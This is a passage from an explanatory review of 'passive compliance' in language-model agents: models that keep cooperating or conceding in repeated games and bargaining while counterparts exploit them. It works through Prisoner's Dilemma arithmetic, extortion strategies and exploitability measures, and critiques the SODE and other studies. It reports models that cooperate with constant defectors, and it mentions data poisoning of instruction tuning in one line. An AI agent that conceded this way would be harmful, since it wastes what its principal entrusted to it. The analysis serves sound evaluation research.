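# Passive compliance and exploitability in instruction-tuned language models

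## What passive compliance means and how repeated games reveal it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now work as agents that negotiate, trade and collaborate with other parties. Some models keep cooperating with a party that is taking advantage of them. Researchers mostly study this in repeated games played for points. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or to defect, which means taking a larger gain at the other's expense.

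*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) reports many such games and includes the reasoning one OpenAI model gave in the middle of a match. Its opponent was Prober, a fixed program that tests whether the other side hits back. By the model's own count, after ten rounds it had cooperated six times and defected four times, while Prober had cooperated twice and defected eight times. Prober must therefore have defected in at least four of the six rounds in which the model cooperated, and in each of those the model scored nothing while Prober received the highest payoff in the game. The model then observed that its opponent tended to defect after the model cooperated, and it defected.

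This model responded, though late. If it had counted the same eight defections and kept cooperating from the eleventh round to the end of the match, it would have shown what *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) calls "passive compliance". *SODE*, short for Social Dynamics Evaluation, presents a set of tests for language-model agents. It describes passive compliance in one place as a reluctance to retaliate against defection, which leaves a model open to exploitation in repeated play, and in another as indiscriminate cooperation with fair and unfair partners alike. The definition has to be slightly wider to cover bargaining too. Passive compliance is continuing to cooperate or concede without adjusting to a counterpart's exploitation.

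*Welfare Diplomacy* (2023) documented this behaviour before it had a name. The paper tested language-model agents in a variant of the board game Diplomacy and found that a single defector could exploit the other players. The agents disarmed while their neighbours were clearly behaving aggressively, and kept attributing peaceful motives to them long after the attacks had begun.

When an agent buys a used car for somebody, that person is its principal and the seller is its counterpart. The simple games usually have no principal. Payne and Alloui-Cros told each model to maximise its total score, so the model played for itself and the opponent was the only other party. In an ordinary chat there may be only a user and no counterpart. A model that agrees with that user at the expense of accuracy shows sycophancy, which is a different failing from passive compliance, even if the two turn out to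 have a common cause.

### From base model to instruction-tuned model

Jung and colleagues attribute passive compliance to instruction-tuned models in particular. To produce such a model, developers start with a base model, which they train on a vast body of text to predict what comes next. Given a question, a base model may answer it or continue with more questions, since either could follow on a web page.

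The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the model to answer each example instruction with a response that a person or another model has written. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) mentions good results from only around ten thousand conversations, compared with trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) for the base model. The "exploitability" in that title refers to data poisoning, in which an attacker slips doctored examples into the training set, and not to a model letting an opponent take advantage of it.

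Developers usually add a further stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the model writes its own responses without being given a correct one. A second model, trained on people's preferences, scores these responses, and the developer adjusts the first model to make high-scoring responses more likely. In some versions, the preferences come from a model instead of people. "Post-training" covers all training after the base model, including demonstrations and preference or reward optimisation.

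Reasoning models, like instruction-tuned models, have been through post-training, but their developers have also trained them to write out extended working before they answer, so they spend more computation on each decision. Jung and colleagues compare two instruction-tuned models (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-12B) with three reasoning models, all of them small. Training to follow instructions need not involve an opponent. A model that learns to oblige its user may also give way to a hostile player, but this is a hypothesis about what carries over from training, and the definition of passive compliance does not assume it.

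### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The game in most of these experiments is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each cell below gives the player's points and then the opponent's.

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round of the game, a player earns more by defecting whatever the opponent does. If the opponent cooperates, defecting earns 5 points instead of 3, and if the opponent defects, it earns 1 instead of 0. Two players who both reason this way get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) sets out this argument in general form.

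Repetition changes the incentive to defect because players can respond to each other's earlier moves. An opponent who defects once against a player that copies its opponent's previous move gains 2 points in that round (5 instead of 3). When the opponent returns to cooperating in the next round, the player defects in response, and the opponent gets 0 instead of 3, for a net loss of 1 point. Against a player that never responds, the same defection gains 2 points with no later loss, so the opponent may as well defect in every round.

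Retaliation therefore cuts the player's own loss, earning it 1 point instead of 0, and makes exploitation unprofitable for an opponent that can change course. An opponent programmed to always defect cannot change course, so a match against it tests only whether the player cuts its own loss.

Reprisal deters defection only if another round may follow. If both players know which round is the last, a strictly rational player defects in it because no reprisal is possible. Nothing done in the round before can then affect the last one, so the player defects there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that people do not behave this way in practice, except in the final few rounds. If the game instead continues after each round with some probability, the expected loss from reprisal is 3 points multiplied by that probability, which exceeds the 2-point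 gain from defecting when the probability is above two thirds. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran tournaments in which the game ended after each round with probability 10%, 25% or 75%. Reprisal can deter defection in the first two but not in the third, where a model that always cooperates makes a different kind of mistake by misjudging how likely the game is to continue.

Repeated-game experiments differ in what they tell models about the game's length. The models in SODE know the exact number of rounds in advance. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), each game lasts thirty rounds, but the prompt states only that there is a good chance of another round.

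### Ten rounds, worked through

The best-known rule for playing the repeated game is tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Here are its scores over ten rounds, alongside those of two simpler rules.

| Player | Opponent | Player's total | Opponent's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | Always cooperates | 30 | 30 |
| Always cooperates | Always defects | 0 | 50 |
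| Tit-for-tat | Always defects | 9 | 14 |

Against a defector, tit-for-tat loses the first round 0 to 5, then defects and earns 1 point in each of the remaining nine rounds. It finishes behind even though it retaliates at the first opportunity, so a losing score does not by itself show passivity. A high cooperation rate does not show it either. If tit-for-tat replaced the unconditional cooperator in the top row, it would also cooperate in all ten rounds and score 30, because the opponent never defects.

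Tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation lead to different scores when the opponent plays its best response. Over ten rounds, an opponent can score at most 32 against tit-for-tat, by cooperating nine times and defecting in the last round, when tit-for-tat can no longer retaliate. Against the unconditional cooperator, the maximum is 50. Exploitability is the gain that a best-responding opponent can make over the payoff from mutual cooperation, which is 30 here. It is therefore 2 points for tit-for-tat and 20 for the unconditional cooperator.

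Tit-for-tat became famous by winning two computer tournaments for which the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs. Axelrod credited its success to four properties: it is nice (never the first to defect), retaliatory, forgiving (it cooperates again as soon as the opponent does) and clear enough for others to predict. Its reputation has since declined. In the closest re-run of his contest, held for the twentieth anniversary of his book, it finished fourteenth of fifty, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, success depends on which other strategies are present. Tit-for-tat is therefore a useful reference point for a language model's play but would be a poor definition of correct play.

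### Generosity, passivity and a bad price

Strict copying has a known weakness. If two tit-for-tat players meet and one defects by accident in round three, the other retaliates, the first copies the retaliation, and they take turns defecting until the end, finishing with 26 points each. If the injured player had not retaliated, it would have scored 27 and its opponent 32. Forgiving the accident would have left it 5 points behind its opponent but 1 point better off than retaliating.

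Generous tit-for-tat always answers cooperation with cooperation, and after a defection it still cooperates with a fixed probability, which is its rate of forgiveness. An opponent gains 2 points from a single defection and loses 3 if the player retaliates. In a long game, occasional defection gains the opponent nothing as long as the player retaliates at least two times in three, so the player can safely forgive up to one defection in three. (The Stanford Encyclopedia gives 25% for these payoffs, but the formula beside it gives one third.) Payne and Alloui-Cros set their rate at 10%, well below this limit. A model that forgives 40% of defections would retaliate more often than not, but an opponent could still gain by defecting occasionally.

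A generous player responds differently to a betrayal than to a friendly move, though less sharply than a strict player would, while a passive player responds to both in the same way. Neither the total amount of cooperation nor a kindly tone is enough to tell them apart. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that models which cooperate consistently often reason explicitly about retaliation and the opponent's strategy. In one example from the Traveler's Dilemma game, Llama 4 Scout calculated that undercutting a cooperative partner would earn it 6 points to the partner's 2, then considered the longer-term consequences. This example is only weak evidence against passivity, because both players had cooperated up to then and the model had no betrayal to respond to.

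Accepting a bad price differs from passive compliance. Every bargainer has a reservation price, the worst price it should accept. Suppose an agent that may pay up to £100 for a bicycle agrees to £120 in its first message. It has lost £20 of its principal's money, but perhaps it misread its instructions or made an arithmetic error, and the seller had not yet shown a pattern of behaviour for it to respond to. Now suppose the seller repeats £120 five times while the agent offers £80, £90, £100, £110 and finally £120. The final price and the £20 loss are the same, so neither distinguishes the two agents. But the second agent keeps conceding to a counterpart that gives nothing back, and only in that case is passive compliance a fair description.

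### What a tester has to settle

A test for passive compliance needs at least one opponent worth cooperating with and one that exploits cooperation. A partner that always cooperates cannot show whether a model retaliates. Testing only against a partner that always defects is not enough either, because a model that defects from the first round regardless of its opponent would appear to resist exploitation. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) used thirteen fixed strategies in its cooperation games, partly because a fixed program follows the same rules against every model, so differences in the results cannot come from the opponent adapting. However, most fixed programs do not search for weaknesses to exploit. One program in Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments does this by keeping a running estimate of whether it faces tit-for-tat, an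 unconditional cooperator or one of two other types, and playing the best reply to the most likely type.

The choice of measure matters as much. The overall cooperation rate records how often the model cooperated, the forgiveness rate records how often it cooperated immediately after its opponent defected, and the score records how many points it earned. The worked examples show that any two of these measures can diverge, so a claim about passive compliance must rest on how the model responds to exploitation, and the score should be reported alongside it.

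A model's play can be compared with tit-for-tat, human players or an earlier version of the same model, and the choice can change the conclusion. *Coopshift* (2026) compares models after supervised fine-tuning with later versions from the same lineages that had received further alignment training. In three of its games, the later versions cooperated more when the game was played once and less when it was repeated. A tester who looked only at single decisions would have wrongly expected the later versions to cooperate more in repeated play.

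The cause of passive compliance is hard to establish because prompt wording, training stage and a general habit of pleasing the user could each produce the same run of cooperative moves. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) found the cooperative tendency already present in the base version of Llama 3 8B, and concludes that instruction tuning restrained it. Attributing a model's passivity to instruction tuning therefore requires testing the base model too, against the same opponents and with as similar a prompt as a base model allows.

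## Testing a model against extortionate and generous opponents

Testing a model for passive compliance requires a panel of opponents, a rule for when the match ends, a record of both players' moves, and measures to compute from that record. The panel can be very broad. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) describes a tournament between language models and 240 established strategies. The models did about as well as the best strategies and sometimes better. They were nice, generous and provocable (they answered defection with defection), and they adapted quickly when an opponent changed strategy mid-match.

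A provocable model is not passively compliant, so this result counts against treating passivity as a general trait of language models, though it does not rule it out in particular ones. A tournament score adds up the results against hundreds of opponents, so a model could lose heavily to the few that exploit it and still finish near the top. Jung and colleagues used a much narrower panel in their SODE tests, with two generous programs and two extortionate ones. The extortionate programs cooperate often enough that the other player gains by cooperating, but defect often enough to score higher than that player.

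### Ending the match and recording the moves

The argument against cooperating when both players know which round is last works backward from that round, and it assumes that both players reason strategically. In the terms of *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance*, mutual defection is then the only equilibrium, meaning the only outcome from which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. But a fixed program does not reason, so a model that defects against it from the first round because of this textbook argument is wrongly treating it as a strategic player.

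Language-model experiments often invite this mistake by revealing when the game will end. Jung and colleagues announce thirty rounds, and the prompt in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* gives the current round number and the total of ten. A random ending is safer. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) had people play a minimum of either 60 or 500 rounds, then ended the game with probability 10% in each further round.

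The record should hold both players' moves in every round, because the same move means different things after different outcomes. By convention, the agent's move comes first in each of the four possible outcomes, so CD means that the agent cooperated and the opponent defected. Jung and colleagues follow this order when they define their measures but put the opponent first when they list the opponents' probabilities, so anyone who rebuilds the SODE opponents should check the order of the letters. A tester who mixes up the two orders will build an opponent that cooperates after being betrayed and never after a successful betrayal, which is nearly the reverse of extortion.

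### Computing the measures

Regime discrimination compares a model's behaviour across whole matches:

regime discrimination = cooperation rate with generous opponents − cooperation rate with extortionate opponents

The conditional cooperation drop compares its behaviour from one round to the next:

conditional cooperation drop = cooperation rate after CC − cooperation rate after CD

Suppose a model reaches mutual cooperation ten times and cooperates in the next round nine of those times. It is betrayed eight times and cooperates in the next round six of those times. The drop in its cooperation rate is 0.90 − 0.75 = 0.15, so betrayal has made it only slightly less cooperative. Forgiveness differs from this drop because it covers every round after an opponent's defection, even when the model had defected too.

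A regime discrimination score near zero is ambiguous, because a player that always cooperates, one that always defects, and one that tosses a coin all score zero. The conditional cooperation drop distinguishes only the constant defector, for which it is undefined because neither CC nor CD ever occurs. It is zero for the other two. A tester therefore has to publish the two cooperation rates as well as the difference between them.

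Exploitability measures what an opponent could take:

exploitability = average payoff of an opponent that best responds to the player − payoff from mutual cooperation

Over ten rounds, an opponent can gain 20 points over mutual cooperation against an unconditional cooperator and 2 against tit-for-tat, or 2 and 0.2 points a round. In a longer match, the first per-round figure stays at 2, while the second shrinks towards zero because the opponent's total gain against tit-for-tat never exceeds 2 points. After the first defection, each consecutive defection earns the opponent 2 points less than mutual cooperation would, and returning to cooperation earns it 3 less. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* (Murase and Baek, 2020) defines a "partner" as a strategy that shares the mutual-cooperation payoff with a copy of itself and never lets a defecting opponent average more than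 that. Tit-for-tat meets this definition only if neither player makes mistakes.

Exploitability has a different formula in poker and other zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) subtracts the opponent's payoff in a Nash equilibrium from its best-response payoff. That baseline makes sense in a two-player zero-sum game because, as *Approximate exploitability* (2020) explains, the game has a single value that an optimal player can guarantee against anyone. The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma has no such value, since cooperative equilibria can exist alongside mutual defection. If a tester used the mutual-defection payoff of 1 as the baseline, the unconditional cooperator would score 4, tit-for-tat 2 and the constant defector 0. The points that tit-for-tat lets a cooperative partner earn would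 count as exploitation.

Measured against a baseline of mutual cooperation, a player that always defects has an exploitability score of −2, because its opponent can earn at most 1 point a round. A player can therefore have low exploitability and still play very poorly. Exploitability is also hard to measure in a language model, because nobody can list all of the model's possible responses and calculate the best reply. The largest gain by any opponent in the panel is a lower bound on the model's exploitability. Testers can raise this bound by adding better exploiters, including opponents trained by reinforcement learning.

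### How an extortionate strategy works

The programs in the SODE panel are zero-determinant strategies, which Press and Dyson (2012) discovered in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*. Such a strategy cooperates with a probability that depends only on which of the four possible outcomes occurred in the previous round. If a player chooses the four probabilities correctly, the two players' long-run scores must lie on a straight line, whatever the other player does. The name comes from the proof, in which the right probabilities make the determinant of a certain matrix zero.

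If cooperation counts as 1 and defection as 0, an extortioner's probability of cooperating in the next round minus its current move must average zero over a long match, because its rate of cooperation cannot rise or fall forever. An extortioner with a factor of 3 chooses its probabilities so that this difference is proportional to its own gain over mutual defection minus three times the agent's gain. That quantity must therefore average zero too, so the extortioner's average gain is three times the agent's.

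The table shows this calculation for the strong extortioner in the SODE panel. Gains are relative to the mutual-defection payoff of 1, and dividing by 13 keeps all the probabilities between 0 and 1.

| Previous round | Extortioner's gain | Agent's gain | Extortioner's gain minus 3 × agent's | Divided by 13 | Chance that the extortioner cooperates next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | −4 | −0.308 | 1 − 0.308 = 0.692 |
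| Only the extortioner cooperated | −1 | 4 | −13 | −1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Only the agent cooperated | 4 | −1 | 7 | 0.538 | 0 + 0.538 = 0.538 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The strong extortioner always defects after the agent defects, as tit-for-tat would, but it cooperates only some of the time after the agent cooperates. Tit-for-tat is the same construction with a factor of 1, at which the two players gain equally. *Zero-determinant strategies in finitely repeated games* (2017) proves that an extortioner is never the first to cooperate. If the agent opens with a defection and waits for the extortioner to cooperate, both players will therefore earn 1 point a round until the agent tries cooperating.

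The generous programs use the mutual-cooperation payoff, 3 points a round, as their reference point. When cooperation is incomplete, the strongly generous program falls three times as far below that payoff as the agent does, so the agent scores higher.

Press and Dyson also prove that a longer memory does not help against a player that remembers one round, and that an opponent cannot move the scores off the line by changing its behaviour from move to move. A language model has the whole match in its prompt, but it still cannot improve the ratio over a long match. Its play only determines where on the line the two scores fall.

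### The best reply to a fixed extortioner

If the agent cooperates in every round, the strong extortioner cooperates with probability 0.692 after cooperating in the previous round and 0.538 after defecting. Its long-run share of cooperative rounds, *x*, therefore satisfies *x* = 0.692*x* + 0.538(1 − *x*), which gives 7/11, or about 64%. The agent earns 3 points in those rounds and nothing in the rest, an average of 1.91 per round. The extortioner earns 3 points in 64% of rounds and 5 in the other 36%, an average of 3.73. If the agent always defects, the extortioner never cooperates and both earn 1 point per round.

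The same calculation for the whole panel gives these averages per round, with the agent's score first.

| Opponent | Agent always cooperates | Agent always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion | 1.91, 3.73 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Mild extortion | 2.54, 3.31 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Mild generosity | 3.00, 3.00 | 1.57, 0.86 |
| Strong generosity | 3.00, 3.00 | 2.23, 0.69 |

Constant cooperation scores higher than constant defection against all four opponents, and no strategy does better against any of them in the long run. In a match of exactly thirty rounds, the agent should defect only in the last round, because the opponent cannot respond.

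This arithmetic implies, though Jung and colleagues do not say so, that a low discrimination score is not by itself a mistake and that an agent with a high one can earn fewer points. An agent that plays perfectly to maximize its own points cooperates with all four programs for 29 rounds and defects in the thirtieth, so its regime discrimination is exactly zero. Tit-for-tat's discrimination score on the same panel would be about +0.89, because it falls into mutual defection with the extortioners after a few rounds. Over thirty rounds with the strong extortioner, it would earn about 32 points on average, compared with 55 for an unconditional cooperator.

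The SODE panel also understates how much an opponent could exploit an unconditional cooperator. The strong extortioner gains only 0.73 points a round over mutual cooperation, whereas a constant defector gains 2. A constant defector is also the better test of passivity, because the agent loses a point each time it cooperates and can never gain anything later in return.

Refusing to cooperate can make sense if the extortioner can change its strategy. Press and Dyson compare this case to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other either accepts the share or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. An agent that refuses hurts itself in the hope of a better offer. If the extortioner's strategy is fixed, refusing can't bring a better offer.

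Against the strong extortioner, the agent scores 0.91 points less in each round of mutual defection than it would by giving in, and 1.09 points more in each later round of full mutual cooperation. It therefore recovers the points lost in ten rounds of refusal after a little more than eight rounds of mutual cooperation, ignoring the round or two needed to restart cooperation. In a thirty-round match, the agent could refuse for about sixteen rounds and still score as much as it would by giving in, provided that the extortioner then cooperated to the end.

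An opponent that can adapt may still choose not to. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* describes matches between people in which a €10 bonus made it worthwhile to play like an extortioner. The victims often defected, even though this lowered their own payoffs, but the extortioners did not return cooperation more often in the last 19 rounds than in the first 30, and in one version of the experiment they returned it less often. D’Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people succeeded in extorting each other only in games where extortion was part of an equilibrium. In the other games, cooperation broke down when people attempted extortion.

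### What people do against the same programs

Jung and colleagues took their four opponents from an experiment on people in Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*. In that experiment, 60 first-year biology students in Kiel and Hamburg each played 60 rounds against one of the programs. They earned ten cents per point, on the same scale of 5, 3, 1 and 0. They did not know how long the game would last or that their opponent was a computer.

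The students cooperated in 67.7% of rounds with the generous programs and 34.2% with the extortionate ones, a regime discrimination of about +0.34. With generous programs, their cooperation rose from 53% in the first ten rounds to 76% in the last ten. With extortionate programs it barely changed, and a third of the students did not cooperate at all in the last ten rounds. The extortionate programs beat every group they faced, but the generous programs earned over 18% more.

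Hilbe and colleagues estimate that when a student cut cooperation with the strong extortioner by 10%, the student lost 1.1 cents a round and the program lost 2.9. The ratio of about 2.6 to 1 is close to the 3 to 1 set by the extortion factor. Many of the students were probably giving up money to resist an unfair split, since more than half said afterwards that equality had influenced their decisions. It seems less likely that they had too little time to learn that cooperation paid best, because students did learn to cooperate with the generous programs, which were just as complicated and offered similar incentives.

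Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with 256 students, varying the number of rounds and whether the students knew they faced a fixed computer program. Students who knew this and played 500 rounds cooperated in 68.4% of rounds with the strong extortioner and 64.5% with the strongly generous program. The difference, a regime discrimination of −0.04, was not statistically significant. Cooperation with the extortioner rose from 56% in the first hundred rounds to 76% in the last hundred, and half of the extortioners earned more than they would have from constant mutual cooperation. In the other conditions, where students played fewer rounds or did not know what their opponent was, they still cooperated more with the generous program.

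People who understand what they are playing against, and have time to learn, end up with a discrimination score near zero. Wang and colleagues suggest two explanations other than weakness: people are less likely to demand fairness from a machine, and a program that acts randomly takes a long time to figure out. The models in the SODE tests were closer to Hilbe's students, who played a short match against an unidentified co-player. A score of zero is unusual compared with those students' scores, but it matches the best achievable score.

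### The SODE results

Jung and colleagues tested five open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. They prompted each model to maximise its total score. Each model played 50 matches of 30 rounds against each of the four programs.

| Model | Regime discrimination | Conditional cooperation drop |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (reasoning) | +0.53 | +0.93 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | +0.33 | +0.47 |
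| Olmo-3-7B-Think (reasoning) | +0.02 | +0.09 |
| Average of reasoning models | +0.29 | +0.49 |
| Gemma-3-12B (instruction-tuned) | +0.07 | +0.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (instruction-tuned) | −0.12 | −0.28 |
| Average of instruction-tuned models | −0.03 | −0.07 |

On average, the reasoning models cooperated much less with extortioners than with generous partners, and much less after a betrayal than after mutual cooperation. The instruction-tuned models did neither. Jung and colleagues conclude that instruction-tuned models fail to resist exploitation, while reasoning models pursue immediate rewards and destroy cooperation that would have benefited them in the long run.

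They base the second half of this diagnosis partly on what Qwen3-8B wrote before choosing. In one match it used *p* for the chance that its opponent would cooperate, calculated that cooperating would earn 3*p* and defecting 4*p* + 1, and defected because the second figure is always larger. The calculation is correct for a single round, but it ignores how defecting now affects *p* in later rounds, which matters most against these opponents.

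To test whether the model could do better, Jung and colleagues added a reminder to the prompt that the move with the best immediate payoff may not lead to the highest total. They tried it on one model of each kind. Qwen3-8B's regime discrimination rose from +0.53 to +0.80, while its conditional cooperation drop hardly changed, from +0.93 to +0.91. It improved because it kept cooperating much more in the generous matches. Its cooperation with extortioners collapsed quickly with or without the reminder.

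The reminder thus made Qwen3-8B a better partner but not noticeably harder to exploit. It also did not make the model maximise its total, although its wording might suggest that goal. A model maximising its total would have cooperated with the extortioners too, and its discrimination score would have fallen towards zero.

With the reminder, Llama's scores improved slightly, from −0.12 and −0.28 to −0.10 and −0.18, but it remained more cooperative after betrayal than after mutual cooperation. Jung and colleagues compare the scores with the reminder to the instruction-tuned averages of −0.03 and −0.07, which makes the reminder look slightly harmful. Those averages include Gemma, which never received the reminder, so the comparison is not evidence that the reminder did harm.

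A second set of tests used single rounds with strangers. The prompt gave a score between −5 and +5 summarising how often the stranger had recently cooperated, and said whether the model's own move would go on a public record. Reasoning models cooperated 53 percentage points more with high-reputation strangers than with low-reputation ones, and instruction-tuned models 37 points more. Making the move public raised cooperation by about 12 points in reasoning models and 4 in instruction-tuned models. Instruction-tuned models therefore do adjust to the other player, at least when the prompt summarises that player's record as a number. In the repeated game, they have to infer it from a list of moves.

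The third set put five copies of one model into a society. Every pair played a ten-round match in each episode, and no copy knew which others it had met before. In some societies, two of the five copies had instructions to be "resilient cooperators", which forgive occasional defections and punish only briefly. Jung and colleagues found that this made the other three copies about 9 percentage points more cooperative among reasoning models, but about 10 points less cooperative among instruction-tuned models.

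That last result does not fit well with the idea that a model simply goes along with its partners. Llama's cooperation fell by about 12 points in the more cooperative society, and Gemma's fell by about 9. Gemma also started defecting almost three rounds earlier, while the timing of Llama's first defection did not change.

### How far the results support the conclusion

Two instruction-tuned models are too few to represent a class, and these two behave so differently that their average describes neither. Gemma responds to betrayal in the expected direction, though weakly. Llama cooperates more after a betrayal than after mutual cooperation, and more with extortioners than with generous partners, which is stranger than passivity. The reasoning group is no more uniform, since Olmo scores lower than Gemma on both measures. If we rank the models by discrimination and ignore how they were trained,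 they divide most naturally into the two with Qwen in their names and the rest.

The group averages hide a similar split in the models' language. Jung and colleagues counted cooperative words such as "trust" and "mutual" and hostile words such as "betray" and "exploit" in the models' explanations of their moves. They report that instruction-tuned models favoured cooperative wording in societies without resilient cooperators. Gemma used more than five cooperative words for each hostile one, but Llama used about six hostile words for each cooperative one.

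The groups also differed in output format. The instruction-tuned models had to reply with a single structured answer containing fewer than 100 words of reasoning, while the reasoning models could first write up to sixty lines of thinking. The gap in the results might come from training or from the extra room to work through the match history, and the experiment cannot separate the two. A tester could separate them by running the same model with and without space to think. Isolating the effect of instruction tuning would also require testing the base versions of Llama and Gemma, which Jung and colleagues did not do.

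The per-model table reports regime discrimination but not the two cooperation rates behind it, so the scores near zero remain ambiguous. In single-round control trials, where the models knew nothing about the stranger, instruction-tuned models cooperated 20% of the time, compared with 60% for reasoning models. This is weak evidence that the instruction-tuned models were not especially cooperative, because there were only ten control trials, compared with a thousand that included reputation scores, and defecting against a stranger in a single round does not show how a model responds to repeated betrayal. Still, models that were generally eager to cooperate would have done so more often.

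Jung and colleagues also interpret the scores against extortioners as evidence that instruction-tuned models are more vulnerable. The reasoning models' scores cluster near mutual defection, while the instruction-tuned models' scores are more spread out, with the opponent further ahead. But the extortioner's strategy keeps it ahead of any agent that earns more than 1 point a round, and the gap widens as the agent earns more. The spread-out scores must therefore include matches in which instruction-tuned models earned more than the reasoning models did. In those matches, the instruction-tuned models let the extortioner take the larger share but lost less value than they would have by refusing.

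The SODE results show that two small instruction-tuned models barely adjusted their cooperation to four opponents that two small Qwen-based reasoning models distinguished between. Llama's negative conditional cooperation drop is direct evidence that it kept cooperating after betrayal, and it fits the definition of passive compliance better than anything in Gemma's results. It does not show that Llama lost points by cooperating, because cooperation was the better reply to these extortioners. A loss would show up in a match against a constant defector, or against an extortioner that offers fairer terms after several rounds of refusal.

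## How models from different developers respond to defection

By 2023, researchers were testing language models against an opponent that always defects, the simplest test for passive compliance. Two models cooperated in every round and scored nothing, while another stopped cooperating after the first round. If exploitable play were a general property of instruction-tuned models, it would appear in models from several developers against the same opponents and persist after small changes to the prompt.

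### What the rates measure

Reciprocation, the counterpart of forgiveness, is the rate at which a player cooperates in the round after its opponent cooperated. Retaliation, in its simplest form, is one minus forgiveness. Niceness is the share of matches in which the player is not the first to defect.

Papers define niceness, retaliation and forgiveness differently. *Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) counts retaliation only when the opponent's defection was unprovoked, and its forgiveness score also accounts for times when the opponent returned to cooperating but the model kept defecting. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, niceness depends only on whether the model cooperates in the first round. A tester should therefore compare a rate with others from the same paper, or recompute it from the moves.

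Forgiveness also covers rounds after mutual defection, so a high rate may partly reflect attempts to restart cooperation. Such attempts are sensible with some opponents but futile with one that always defects.

### The first comparisons

In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2023 preprint, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had five models play ten-round games against each other and against three simple programs. In each round, both players got 8 points if they both cooperated and 5 if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 10 and the other player got 0. The table gives the results against the program that always defected, where a player that also defected in every round would have scored 50.

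| Model | Rounds in which it cooperated | Points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1 of 10 | 45 |
| Claude 2 | 2 of 10 | 40 |
| text-davinci-003 | 6 of 10 | 20 |
| text-davinci-002 | 10 of 10 | 0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 10 of 10 | 0 |

The models in the last two rows are clear cases of passive compliance in a repeated game. One is from OpenAI and the other is from Meta. OpenAI also made the model at the top of the table.

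GPT-4, by contrast, never cooperated again with a program that defected in the first round and cooperated ever after. Akata and colleagues call this behavior unforgiving, and it persisted under most of their changes to the option names, the currency and the story around the game. Because the program never retaliated, GPT-4 scored 90 points, compared with the 72 it would have scored by cooperating from the second round on. It defected from the start when the researchers told it in advance how this opponent would play. When they instead told it that players sometimes make mistakes, it began cooperating again after the program's defection.

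Fontana and colleagues used longer matches and opponents that varied more in how often they defected. Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 each played 100 rounds against opponents that cooperated at random with a fixed probability, and the researchers repeated every match 100 times. They also tested the models on the rules and the history of play, and found that Llama 2 lost track of the totals unless the prompt stated them.

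Llama 3 cooperated almost fully with an opponent that always cooperated, but in fewer than 30% of rounds with every other opponent. Llama 2 hardly cooperated with opponents that cooperated less than 40% of the time, but became forgiving once an opponent's cooperation rate reached about 70%. GPT-3.5 changed more gradually. It still cooperated in 20% to 40% of rounds with opponents that mostly defected, and it did not cooperate fully even with one that never defected.

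Fontana and colleagues describe Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 as more cooperative than people, based on earlier experiments in which people played the Prisoner's Dilemma against each other. The models played opponents that moved at random. Because these opponents don't react to earlier moves, defecting always scores better on average. On the standard payoffs, if the opponent cooperates with probability *p*, the model averages 3*p* points by cooperating and 1 + 4*p* by defecting. It therefore loses an average of 1 + *p* points each time it cooperates, so forgiving a defection leads to the largest loss against the opponents that cooperate most often. Llama 3 cooperated grudgingly, which can seem unpleasant, but it lost the fewest points.

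Llama 2 behaved differently in the two studies. In the study by Akata and colleagues, it never defected against an opponent that always defected. In the later study's longer matches, it took five to ten rounds to settle on defection, so a ten-round match could have ended before the change showed. The later study's prompt also explicitly told the model to score as many points as possible in the long run.

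Llama 2 kept defecting when its prompt included only the last ten rounds. With the full history, it gradually returned to cooperation, and after round 50 it cooperated fully with an opponent that always defected. Fontana and colleagues suggest that the model generally tended to choose positive options and used long prompts poorly. Llama 3 kept defecting with the full history. GPT-3.5 shifted to defection more slowly than either Llama model, regardless of how much history its prompt included.

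### Twenty-five models on the same games

In the widest comparison so far, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (April 2026), Felipe Affonso of Oklahoma State University tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, in 51,906 trials. The models behaved similarly in auctions, coordination games and tests of strategic depth, but in the ten cooperation games their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

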